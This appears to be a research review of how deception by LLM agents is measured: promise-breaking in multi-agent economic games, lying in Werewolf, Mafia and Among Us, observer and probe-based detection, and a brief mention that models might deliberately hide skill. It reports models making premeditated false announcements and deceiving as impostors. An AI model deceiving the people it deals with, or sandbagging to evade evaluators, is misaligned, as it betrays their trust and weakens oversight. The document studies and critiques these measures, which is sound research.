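An agent judges a partner's reliability partly from its promises, so it matters how often agents do what they announce. Researchers can measure this without asking anyone about trust, because both the announcement and the action are recorded.

### Plan, announcement and action

Shi and colleagues also recorded what each agent planned before it spoke. They ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five, in six games of ten rounds each. Every round had three stages:

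1. Each agent privately wrote down the action it intended to take, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
2. The agents announced their actions one after another, and each saw the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.

The agents then learned what everyone had done and earned, and gave one another trust scores from 1 to 5. They saw these scores when planning the next round. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect earnings, and the prompts told the agents to maximise their own outcome.

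Affonso's test included versions of four of the games: the split restaurant bill, the crowded bar, the shared resource (here fish in a lake) and the public goods game. The other two are the volunteer's dilemma and the weakest-link game. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer earns 0 and everyone else earns 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5. In the weakest-link game, each agent chooses a costly effort from 0 to 5, and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

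Shi and colleagues define promise deception as announcing something other than the planned action. A broken commitment, meaning an action that differs from the announcement, counts as premeditated if the announcement also differed from the plan:

premeditation rate = breaks in which the announcement differed from the plan / all breaks

The table shows one example from each possible category in the volunteer's dilemma, with the share of GPT-5.2's decisions in that category. Each category also includes its example with "volunteer" and "refuse" swapped.

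| Plan | Announcement | Action | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Volunteer | Volunteer | Fully honest | 52.4% |
| Refuse | Volunteer | Volunteer | Intended deception | 18.4% |
| Volunteer | Volunteer | Refuse | Impulsive break | 27.9% |
| Refuse | Volunteer | Refuse | Premeditated break | 1.3% |

GPT-5.2 therefore broke 29.2 percent of its announcements (27.9 + 1.3). Its premeditation rate was 4.5 percent (1.3 / 29.2), and its rate of promise deception was 19.7 percent (18.4 + 1.3).

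"Intended deception" is a harsh name for some of these cases, because the agent changed its mind without misleading anyone. For example, an agent might plan to refuse, hear four others refuse, announce that it will volunteer, and then volunteer as promised.

In the three games where agents choose a number, an action can also match neither the plan nor the announcement. An agent might plan to catch five fish, announce three and catch four. Under the formula, this counts as premeditated, but Shi and colleagues write that they do not count such cases, so the premeditation rates for these games are less certain.

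### How often agents broke their word

The table gives the percentage of announcements that each model broke when it played with copies of itself. The premeditation rate, calculated from the published shares, is in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill | 96.7 (99.9) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (99.8) |
| Crowded bar | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
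| Fishing | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Public goods | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest link | 15.3 (76) | 0 | 25.0 (75) |

Each model's rate of broken announcements varied by more than 60 percentage points between games. Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranges from 0 to 98.6 percent, but the 0 is Claude's and the 98.6 is Llama's. Llama broke the most announcements in five of the games and the fewest in the fishing game, so a ranking of models by honesty would depend on the choice of game.

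Across all 18 combinations, 79 percent of the broken promises were premeditated. The rate was highest in the restaurant game, where a selfish diner's best dish is the same no matter what the others announce. It was much lower for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma and the bar game, where the best choice depends on what the others do. An agent that hears new information has a reason to abandon its plan, so a low premeditation rate may reflect the game as much as the agent's honesty.

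### Changes over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over time. The table shows the percentage of announcements broken in selected rounds.

| Pattern | Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | GPT-5.2, restaurant bill | 90 | 97 | 100 | 92 |
| Rapid fall | Claude, restaurant bill | 100 | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| Rapid fall | Claude, public goods | 100 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
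| Rapid fall | GPT-5.2, public goods | 97 | 62 | 11 | 5 |
| Gradual fall | Claude, fishing | 95 | 76 | 48 | 41 |
| Rise | GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10 | 19 | 36 | 33 |

A one-round test would have rated Claude as always lying in both the restaurant game and the public goods game. Some combinations fit none of the patterns. For example, Llama's rate in the volunteer's dilemma fell from 98 to 41 percent in the second round, then rose to 70 percent.

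A falling rate also doesn't mean that the agents cooperated more. In this public goods game, each agent starts with 5 tokens, and the group's average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. In the last round, GPT-5.2's agents had an average payoff of 5.03, so they contributed an average of about 0.06 tokens. They had become honest by announcing that they would give almost nothing. Claude's agents had an average payoff of 6.07, so they contributed an average of about 2.1 tokens. The two models' honesty scores in that round, 95 and 92 percent, don't reflect this difference.

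### Two broken promises with opposite effects

The restaurant game, known as the diner's dilemma, shows why the direction of a broken promise matters. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in enjoyment and pays 1.20 more, a fifth of the 6 added to the bill, for a net gain of 3.80 whatever the others order. Each of the other four also pays 1.20 more. Each diner earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

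GPT-5.2 and Llama broke almost all their announcements in this game, but in opposite directions.

| | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Usual announcement | Cheap | Expensive |
| Usual order | Expensive | Cheap |
| Announcements broken | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Average payoff | 2.00 | 2.99 |
| Effect of a break on the diner | +3.80 | −3.80 |
| Effect on the other four together | −4.80 | +4.80 |
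| Average trust in the others (1 to 5) | 1.17 | 1.07 |

The two effects compare each order with the one the diner announced, keeping the others' orders unchanged. By breaking their word, Llama's agents treated one another better than they had promised. Yet they gave one another almost the lowest possible trust score, perhaps because the scale defined a 1 as someone who "will definitely defect/lie", which combines defecting with lying. Llama's announcements could even have been useful, because a listener who notices that statements are false 98 percent of the time can learn nearly as much from them as from statements that are true 98 percent of the time.

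GPT-5.2's announcements look more like ordinary lies, but they harmed no one in these groups. A listener loses by believing "I'll order cheap" only if it orders cheap in return and gives up 3.80. The GPT agents' plans describe an attempt to mislead, but all five ordered the expensive dish every time and earned exactly 2.00, so none of them acted on the false announcements. Agents can therefore break nearly 100 percent of their promises while benefiting their listeners or having no effect on them.

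In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play one-round versions of the same six games and found that the models broke 56.6 percent of their announcements. They sort these breaks by who gains. A break is "selfish" if the agent gains and the group loses, "altruistic" if the group gains at the agent's expense, "win-win" if the agent gains without harming the group, and "sabotaging" if neither gains. If total earnings measure the group's welfare, GPT-5.2's breaks in the restaurant game were selfish and Llama's were altruistic.

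One weakness of this scheme is that it calculates the effect of each broken announcement as if every other agent kept its word. Suppose only one agent announces that it will volunteer, and it then refuses. The scheme labels this sabotage, but the agent may have gambled that another agent would change its mind, which isn't absurd when agents break more than half of all announcements.

### Groups that mix models

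GPT-5.2's false announcements become more serious when it plays with other models. Shi and colleagues placed one agent in a group with four copies of a different model and compared their payoffs in the restaurant game. The table covers groups in which the lone agent announced first.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Others' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | −1.55 |
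| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | −2.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | +1.55 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | +4.04 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama did no better when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and to −0.10 among Claude agents.

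In Shi and colleagues' view, the gaps arise because Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. The payoffs allow a partial check of this explanation. Among four diners who always order the expensive dish, Llama earns 2 if it does the same and −1.80 if it orders the cheap one. An average of 0.02 therefore means that Llama ordered the cheap dish about 52 percent of the time. By the same calculation, it did so about 31 percent of the time among GPT agents. Among its own copies it almost always ordered the cheap dish, even though they kept announcing "expensive". Llama's orders therefore varied with the other diners, but it did not simply match what they announced.

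The study's measure of "compliance" counts how often one agent's action matches another's announcement. A lone Llama matched the Claudes' announcements 55 percent of the time, while the Claudes matched Llama's 80 percent of the time, the reverse of what the explanation suggests. But these figures don't settle the question either, because a diner who always orders the expensive dish will match every announcement of "expensive" by coincidence. To measure influence, an experimenter would have to change one announcement, keep everything else the same and see whether the order changed.

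A payoff gap does not always mean exploitation. In the bar game, an agent that goes to the bar gets 10 if fewer than half the agents go and −5 otherwise, and an agent that stays home gets 0. When one Claude agent played with four Llamas and announced last, it averaged 8.55 and the Llamas averaged 0.04. The 8.51 gap is the largest in the study, although Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in this game as below 0.40. The Llamas almost always stayed home, so Claude had the bar to itself. Its gain did not lower their payoffs, whereas in the restaurant game every expensive dish adds to the other diners' bills.

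Some results for groups with two minority agents are hard to interpret. Two Llamas among three GPT agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents, although a single Llama earned less. In the fishing game, when a lone GPT agent among Llamas announced first, it broke 62 percent of its announcements and the Llamas broke 18 percent of theirs. With two GPT agents, the GPT agents broke 16 percent and the Llamas 92 percent. The number of minority agents could have an effect this large, but accidentally swapping the two models' labels would produce a similar pattern, so these results need checking.

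The groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents show that honesty can have little effect on payoffs. The group of four Claude agents and one GPT agent broke 10 percent of its announcements, while the group of four GPT agents and one Claude agent broke 66 percent. Every agent in both groups earned 2.00 because they all ordered the expensive dish.

### Other ways to flag a lie

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied promises in groups with a manager. Five agents each received 20 tokens per round and could contribute to a common pot. In most of the experiments, a manager could punish or reward them, and in many the agents elected the manager. Software extracted promises that contained a number, such as "I will contribute 15 tokens". GPT-4o-mini interpreted vaguer ones and counted a promise of a high contribution as 17.5 tokens, a medium one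 as 11 and a low one as 3.5.

The researchers flag a lie if the contribution differs from the promise by more than 5 tokens or 25 percent of the promised amount. Promises can't exceed 20 tokens, so 25 percent is never more than 5 tokens, and the 5-token limit has no effect. An agent that says it believes in cooperation might be recorded as promising 17.5 tokens and counted as lying if it gives 13. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that inferring promises this way adds errors, and that GPT-4o-mini might be biased towards GPT-4o, one of the six models it judged.

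In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty copies of GPT-5 mini built industries and armies while using up a shared biosphere. Agents could announce whom they would attack on the next turn, and a fixed rule compared each announcement with what the agent then did. Naming a target but not attacking counted as a bluff, naming one target but attacking another as a diversion, and promising peace before attacking as a backstab.

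In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) used Werewolf, a hidden-role game in which two secret werewolves try to outlast six villagers. They prompted one player to help its team, to care only about its own survival or to work for the other side. The researchers converted the players' private reasoning and public statements into numbers that represent their meaning, then had an algorithm group similar texts rather than flag individual lies. They also asked the other players whether anyone had such a hidden objective.

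| Study | What it compares | What flags a lie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Announcement and action | Any mismatch | 0 to 98.6% of announcements |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Public promise and contribution | A 25% threshold, with GPT-4o-mini reading vague promises | 13.3% of promises for Qwen Plus across all experiments, far less for the others |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Announced and actual attack | Any mismatch | 44% of announcements, or 65% if the prompt allowed lying |
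| Fauchard and colleagues | Private reasoning and public speech | No individual flag | Other players answered "none" over 90% of the time |

These rates can't be ranked against one another because the studies define a broken promise differently and give agents different numbers of options. An agent that promises 5 tokens and gives 4 breaks its word under Shi and colleagues' rule but not under Seyedin and colleagues'. An agent that chose at random would break half its announcements in the restaurant game but five in six in the fishing game, where it can catch anything from 0 to 5 fish.

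The rule in the sustainability game also counts changes of mind as lies. Suppose an agent threatens its neighbour, the neighbour builds a larger army, and the agent calls off an attack that would now fail. The threat was sincere and it worked, but the rule counts it as a bluff. Having agents write a private plan before each announcement would help distinguish changes of mind from lies. Permission to lie does seem to have changed the agents' behaviour, since the share of diversions doubled from 17 to 34 percent. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4 and 2 percent of all announcements, but agents may have broken a larger share of their peace promises.

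Seyedin and colleagues found that some models' honesty depended on who could see the manager's punishments. When everyone saw them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke no promises. When even the punished agent didn't know who had punished it, they broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of their promises. These differences come from at most five runs per condition and are reported without margins of error. Qwen Plus barely changed, at 21.4 and 21.7 percent. A score based on public promises can also miss much dishonesty. Agents privately offered rewards for votes, and the parties kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace.

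Public announcements made agents contribute more often, despite the broken promises. In groups without a manager, the share of decisions in which agents contributed anything rose from 59 percent to 92 percent with public messages, but only to 70 percent with private messages alone.

In Werewolf, an algorithm sorted the players' private reasoning into groups that largely matched their objectives, while their public statements overlapped. The disloyal players may have hidden their aims well, but the algorithm may also have partly detected repeated instructions, since their reasoning often repeated the prompt, with lines such as "My sole objective is survival". Their private choices are better evidence. The doctor can protect one player each night, and when Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 played this role, it protected itself 38 percent of the time if told to survive and 6 percent of the time if loyal to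 its team.

None of these methods distinguishes promises that an agent chose to break from promises it could never have kept. For example, a purchasing agent might promise to phone a supplier tomorrow even though its harness provides no telephone and no way to resume the task. *Empty Commitments* (2026) treats such promises as a separate problem because the agent is already unable to keep them when it makes them.

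### Whether a written plan shows intent

A premeditation rate relies on the agents' self-reported plans, which may not reflect what drives the model's choice. Shi and colleagues' prompts make the rate even harder to interpret. The planning prompt asks separately what the agent will do and what it will announce, which may suggest that the two can differ. Later prompts then show the agent its own plan, so an agent that acts as planned may be following the text in its prompt.

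The one-round experiments in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* had no planning stage. GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of broken promises and graded how aware each model seemed of breaking its word. Most of the models usually showed no such awareness. However, the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models could not plan a lie of their own. These results therefore don't contradict the other study's 79 percent premeditation rate, but that rate may not apply to agents that are not asked for a plan.

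The agents sometimes departed from the plans shown in their prompts, mostly where the other agents' announcements gave them a reason to. In the volunteer's dilemma, 46 percent of GPT-5.2's decisions were cases of intended deception or impulsive breaking, and in all of them it acted against its plan. In the restaurant game, it did so in only 0.1 percent of its decisions.

Four changes to the experiment would provide stronger evidence:

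- **Hide the plan** from the agent after it has written it. If the agent still acts as planned, the plan predicted its behaviour without serving as an instruction.
- **Edit the plan** so that "order expensive" becomes "order cheap". If the order changes too, the written text helps to cause the action.
- **Skip the planning stage.** If GPT-5.2 still broke about 97 percent of its announcements in the restaurant, it would not need a written plan to do so.
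- **Tell the agent that nobody will read its announcement**, so that misleading the others can no longer help it.

Only the last change tests why the agent lies. An agent might announce "cheap" and order "expensive", just as it planned, but make the announcement for a different reason than the one in its plan. The stated reason may be to win trust, while the model actually announces "cheap" because that is polite and orders the expensive dish because it pays 3.80 more. If it makes the same announcement when nobody will read it, winning trust is probably not the real reason.

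These tests would be cheap. Shi and colleagues published their code and estimate that all 126 of their conditions cost about $1,685 to run. At that price, testing each change on a single model across its 18 conditions would cost about $240.

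## Hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, a few players receive a secret role and usually lose if the others discover it. The experimenter therefore knows in advance why these players would mislead the others, whereas in a promise game the experimenter has to work out the reason.

Most of the research uses three such games. In Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff invented in 1986, the mafia know one another, while the other players, called bystanders, know only their own roles. Everyone talks and votes to remove one player each day, and the mafia remove a bystander each night. The bystanders win by voting out all the mafia, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players. Werewolf has the same structure and usually adds special villagers, such as a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who protects one player. Among Us takes place on a spaceship, where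 crewmates do small tasks while impostors kill them and pretend to work. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss their suspicions and vote. The crewmates can also win by finishing all their tasks.

Researchers like these games because the software assigns every role and, in Among Us, records every movement. They can therefore check "I'm a crewmate" against the list of roles and "I was in Medbay" against the log. Much of the talk can't be checked this way because it consists of opinions, such as "Blue seems nervous", or suggestions, such as "Let's all check Electrical". The experimenter knows who has a reason to lie but still has to establish which statements are lies, since an impostor may tell the truth to win trust and a crewmate may be mistaken.

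### Win rates and ratings

The simplest metric is how often the deceivers win. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games with 18 models, using five crewmates and two impostors per game. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for its games as an impostor ("Deception Elo") and one for its games as a crewmate ("Detection Elo"). If an impostor has rating I and the crewmates' average rating is C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

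E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400))

After the game, an agent's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the agent's predicted chance of winning. Against equally rated crewmates, a win adds 16 points. An impostor rated 200 points higher than the crewmates has a 76 percent predicted chance of winning, so a win adds only about 8 points and a loss subtracts about 24.

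The ratings allow for the strength of the opponents, but they still depend only on who won, and bad liars can win often. Take a game of Mafia with two mafia and eight bystanders. Suppose the mafia lie so badly that each of them is twice as likely to be the player voted out as any one bystander. Once two mafia and four bystanders are left, the vote hits a mafia member with probability 4/8. If it misses, the next night kill leaves two of each and the mafia win. If it hits, the surviving mafia member faces three bystanders after the night kill and has a 3/5 chance of escaping the next vote, which is enough to win. From this position, the mafia's chance of winning is

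0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

The same calculation, carried back to the first day, gives these results:

| A mafia member's risk in each vote, compared with a bystander's | Games the mafia win |
|---|---|
| Half | 92% |
| The same | 78% |
| Double | 55% |

Mafia players whose lies have no effect win 78 percent of their games, and those whose talk gives them away still win more than half.

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) had 21 models play more than 8,700 games of Among Us and asked the players during meetings what they believed about one another. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with its skill at detecting impostors, but its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with how well it deceived and at 0.47 with how well it survived.

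In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, where agents see images and move through a three-dimensional space. When GPT-4.1-mini played all the roles, impostors won 60 percent of matches against crewmates with one arrangement of memory and planning, and 25 percent against crewmates with another. The impostors' configurations were the same in both sets. Crewmates won 55 of these 96 matches, all by finishing their missions and none by voting, so the win rate mostly measured whether impostors could kill crewmates before they finished. In a separate trial, impostors won a match without killing anyone because time ran out.

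### How often an observer finds the deceiver

A more direct test is to show an observer the conversation and ask who was lying. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) did this with 35 games of Mafia in which ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them mafia, could speak whenever they chose. For comparison, it used 28 games from an existing dataset of games played by online workers. The researchers removed the lines that revealed players' roles, then had GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day and name two mafia members.

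| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| At least one correct, by guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both correct | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Both correct, by guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, but the evidence for this is weak. The percentages come from 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones, and some of these are the same game cut off at different days. Even if every transcript were independent, the 6.4-point gap in the first row would have a standard error of about 7 points. The human groups were also slightly smaller on average, which made guessing easier and explains part of the gap. On the fourth day the order reversed, and the detector found at least one mafia member in 78 percent of model games and 62.5 percent of human games, but only 9 model games and 8 human games lasted that long.

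The two sets of conversations also differed in length. GPT-4o wrote about 110 words per message, or roughly 29,500 per game, while people wrote about six per message, or roughly 430 per game. Kao and colleagues reply that the detector did better when it saw more days, so long transcripts did not overwhelm it. But later days also bring more votes and deaths, which are useful clues whatever the players say. A detector might also find mafia harder to spot among wordy bystanders because everyone sounds alike. An experimenter could separate these explanations by limiting both GPT-4o and people to short messages.

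### Labels for single statements

An observer who names the right player may have relied on votes rather than lies. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, therefore collected a judgement on every statement in 100 games of Werewolf. Each game had four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor. After speaking, an agent privately recorded whether its statement was deceptive and, if so, how. The other players recorded whether they thought it was deceptive and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The software kept a running score for each pair of players:

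new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × old suspicion

If an agent's suspicion of a player is 0.4 and it scores the player's next statement at 0.9, the running score rises to 0.75. This design can measure lying and detection separately, which a win rate can't. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, with 20 undecided, but the werewolves would win about 77 percent of games if every vote removed a random player and the special roles did nothing.

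The table compares the players' judgements with the speakers' own labels.

| | Speaker's label: deceptive | Speaker's label: honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer flagged it** | 702 | 213 |
| **Observer did not flag it** | 526 | 270 |

Observers flagged 57 percent of the deceptive statements and 44 percent of the honest ones, so they could barely tell them apart. Of the statements they flagged, 77 percent were deceptive, only slightly more than the 72 percent of all statements that were deceptive. Their overall accuracy was 57 percent, while flagging every statement would have been right 72 percent of the time. The suspicion scores were similarly weak, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.58. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

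The speakers' own labels are an unreliable measure of deception. Villagers labeled 71 percent of their own statements deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76 percent, although villagers had no secret role to protect. They may have been counting caution or incomplete answers as deception.

WOLF's published figures also conflict. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31 percent of werewolf turns, while the results section analyses 324 statements and gives a deception rate of 69.4 percent across all roles. At the stated average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would come from only ten games. The counts in the table also don't match the stated accuracy of 52 percent or detection rate of 48 percent. Agarwal and colleagues write that observers catch fabrications more reliably than omissions, but in their figures observers flagged 40 percent of fabrications, 58 percent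 of omissions and 51 percent of honest statements. The method is worth reusing, but the results need to be recalculated from the logs.

### Falsehood, omission and vagueness

Two studies of Among Us reached opposite results about deception. Both divided it into falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out something relevant) and equivocation (being vague or evasive). Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games with Meta's Llama 3.2, each with four to eight players. Ahn and colleagues labelled 23 types of deception in 192 matches, each played by copies of either GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B. The second column is calculated from Ahn and colleagues' counts of verbal deception.

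| | Llama 3.2 | GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2.2% | 92% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 7% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1% |
| Missing or unclear | 6.0% | none listed |

The models may really differ, but the two studies also label deception differently. Milkowski and Weninger's scheme has no category for an honest statement. In a separate analysis, they classed 98 percent of all utterances as attempts to get others to do something, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Such a sentence is neither true nor false, and a labeller that has to choose a form of deception may well pick equivocation. Ahn and colleagues looked only for deception by impostors, and eight of their twelve verbal types are forms of falsification. The most common, accusing somebody else, makes up more than a third of the verbal deception they counted.

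Both studies used models to do the labelling. Milkowski and Weninger used Google's Gemini, which agreed with human coders on 86 percent of a sample of 50 utterances, while the two humans agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Because the sample was small, Gemini's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74 to 93 percent. If the sample resembled the full data, it also contained only about one falsification, too few to show whether Gemini recognises outright lies. Gemini gave the same label in three runs for 87 percent of utterances, but this shows only that it is consistent. Ahn and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, although it was also one of the players being judged. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human labels, compared with 0.80 between two humans.

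Neither study found that deceptive talk helped much in winning games. In the Llama games, no type of deception predicted victory. Equivocation rose with the number of players voted out, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion, although games with more votes also contain more talk. In Minecraft, impostor wins correlated most strongly with killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41), and only weakly with accusing others (0.16). This comparison favours killing, because each kill by definition brings an impostor closer to winning. Pretending to do missions separated the best impostors from the worst more clearly in a later comparison of models, where the three best did it 12.6 times per game and the three worst 1.9 times. A test based only on the conversation would therefore miss much of the deception.

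### Signs of lying in the wording

If deceivers used words differently, a monitor could catch them without knowing the facts. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Each game had three ordinary wolves, a wolf king, four ordinary villagers and four villagers with special powers.

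Comparing all wolves with all villagers would be misleading, because a Seer who reports an inspection uses different words from a villager with nothing to report. Cui and colleagues showed this with a simple text classifier, which distinguished the wolf side from ordinary villagers 88 percent of the time, but also distinguished special villagers from ordinary ones, who were on the same side, 90 percent of the time. They therefore compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, and adjusted for the model and the length of each statement.

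Wolves used very slightly more words expressing certainty and uncertainty, with differences of about 0.07 dictionary matches per 100 words or word parts. The clearest apparent sign of a wolf, emotional language, depended almost entirely on one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Without it, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. Three human raters who did not know the roles scored 392 statements on scales from 0 to 3. They gave wolves higher scores for excessive explanation (by 0.42), presenting themselves as trustworthy (0.32), talking about themselves (0.26) and emotional emphasis (0.19). The raters' emotion scores correlated only weakly with the dictionary's (0.16).

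Five model judges, each shown two labelled examples from each side, identified the speaker's side from one statement with 61 to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These results describe how wolves talk but don't isolate deception, because Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was false, and wolves differ from villagers in what they know as well as in what they want.

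### Detection from a model's internal activity

Another approach examines the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for each token (a word or part of one). A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers. Training selects the weights that best separate honest examples from dishonest ones. Researchers need access to the model's internals, so most of this work uses models that anyone can download.

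Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the 20th of 40 layers in Microsoft's Phi-4, using the last ten tokens of each example. They used four sets of data:

- **TruthfulQA**, factual questions with right and wrong answers.
- **DishonestQA**, the same questions and answers with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest.
- **RepEng**, contrasting honest and dishonest examples from earlier research.
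- **Among Us**, the logs of their own games.

A probe trained only on RepEng detected lying in Among Us with an AUC of 0.94 and deception with an AUC of 0.99. The probes trained on dishonesty failed on plain TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest that a wrong answer in the text doesn't mean the model is trying to deceive. When they had Phi-4 continue from false answers, it often went back to making true statements. For instance, it completed "If you cross your eyes for too long, they will get" by saying that they will get tired and sore.

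The probe's high scores in the game may come from recognising the impostor role rather than detecting lies. GPT-4o-mini produced the labels after seeing each player's role and private reasoning, and its deception label closely matched whether the player was an impostor. An impostor's prompt states its role at the start, so a probe that only recognised the role would score well without detecting any lies. Recognising the role would also help with the lying label, because crewmates almost never lie. The probe also reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". A stricter test would compare true and false statements by impostors only.

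*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) avoided this problem in a different setting. It compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so the text did not show which model was lying. A newer and more complex probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94 percent of the lies with 3 percent false alarms. The paper's probes are designed to detect statements that the model believes are false, not true statements that an impostor uses to mislead.

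A probe with a high AUC can also miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by agents that use software tools had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 57 percent of the cases at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 19 percent when the false alarm rate was 1 percent. A company that monitors thousands of honest messages a day needs few false alarms, so the catch rate at a strict threshold matters more to it than the AUC.

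### What an assigned role can show

An agent that lies well as a werewolf shows a capability for deception but not a propensity for it, because the rules give it little chance of winning honestly. The agents that broke their promises without any assigned role are better evidence of propensity, as would be a purchasing agent that lied about its budget to get a lower price. *Four Bridges* (2026) tries to measure propensity with a game between an informed agent and uninformed ones.

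Even as tests of capability, these games may give scores that are too low. A model trained to be honest may play a werewolf badly because it avoids lying, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso warn that a future model might deliberately hide its skill. The scores may also overstate how well a model would do in unfamiliar situations, because models have probably read about Among Us during training, including how impostors behave. Kao and colleagues' detector justified its guesses by what is "typical of mafia behavior". In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues criticise other multi-agent tests for relying on familiar games.

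Changing the rules of a game can show how much a model relies on known tactics. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a jester, who wants to look suspicious. A villager in the ordinary game can do well by always voting for the most suspicious player, but with a jester present, the villager also has to work out why that player looks suspicious.

### Whether models lie better than they detect lies

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that newer models and those trained to reason had much higher impostor ratings, but their crewmate ratings were no better than those of smaller models. They conclude that progress improves deception more than detection. Agarwal and colleagues start from the same hypothesis, but WOLF doesn't test it across models of different strengths.

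Mirakhor found the reverse among downloadable models, where larger ones were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving. The results probably differ because Golechha and Garriga-Alonso measured wins, while Mirakhor measured players' beliefs. A stronger model may win more as an impostor because it plans its kills better. Crewmates also play in a team of five and impostors in a team of two, so when a team mixes models, a good detector affects the result less than a good deceiver does, and its rating rises more slowly.

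Ahn and colleagues found that, across 12 models and 1,152 matches, models that won more as impostors also won more as crewmates (correlation 0.71). This fits neither account and suggests that general skill at the game matters in both roles. Mirakhor reports a negative correlation (−0.62) between detecting impostors and surviving as one, but this comes from self-play, where the same model plays both sides, so a model that is good at detecting impostors also faces better detectors when it plays the impostor.

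Games between copies of one model can't show whether a lie succeeded because the liar was skilled or because the target was gullible. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to show the model's lies to people, show people's lies to the model, and compare both results with how well people detect one another's lies. Kao and colleagues applied their detector to human games, but no human players judged GPT-4o's lies.

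## Negotiation experiments

Unlike a hidden-role game, in which one team wins and the other loses, a negotiation can leave both sides better off. They still have to divide the gain, and each side wants to know the worst price the other would accept.

### One sale in numbers

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent pay up to $100 for a component, and a supplier lets its sales agent accept as little as $60. These limits are the agents' reservation prices, at which a deal is worth no more to them than walking away. Any price from $60 to $100 is in the range of possible agreement. The surplus from a deal is the $40 difference between the limits, and the price determines only how the agents divide it. At $75, the buyer gains $25, or 62.5 percent of the surplus, and the seller gains $15.

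If the buyer's limit were $50, every price would breach at least one side's limit, and the right outcome would be no deal.

When the agents negotiate several terms, the surplus can grow. If faster delivery costs the supplier $5 and is worth $15 to the buyer, adding it to the deal raises the surplus from $40 to $50.

Researchers use six main metrics, and each leaves something out. The "principal" is the person or company the agent acts for.

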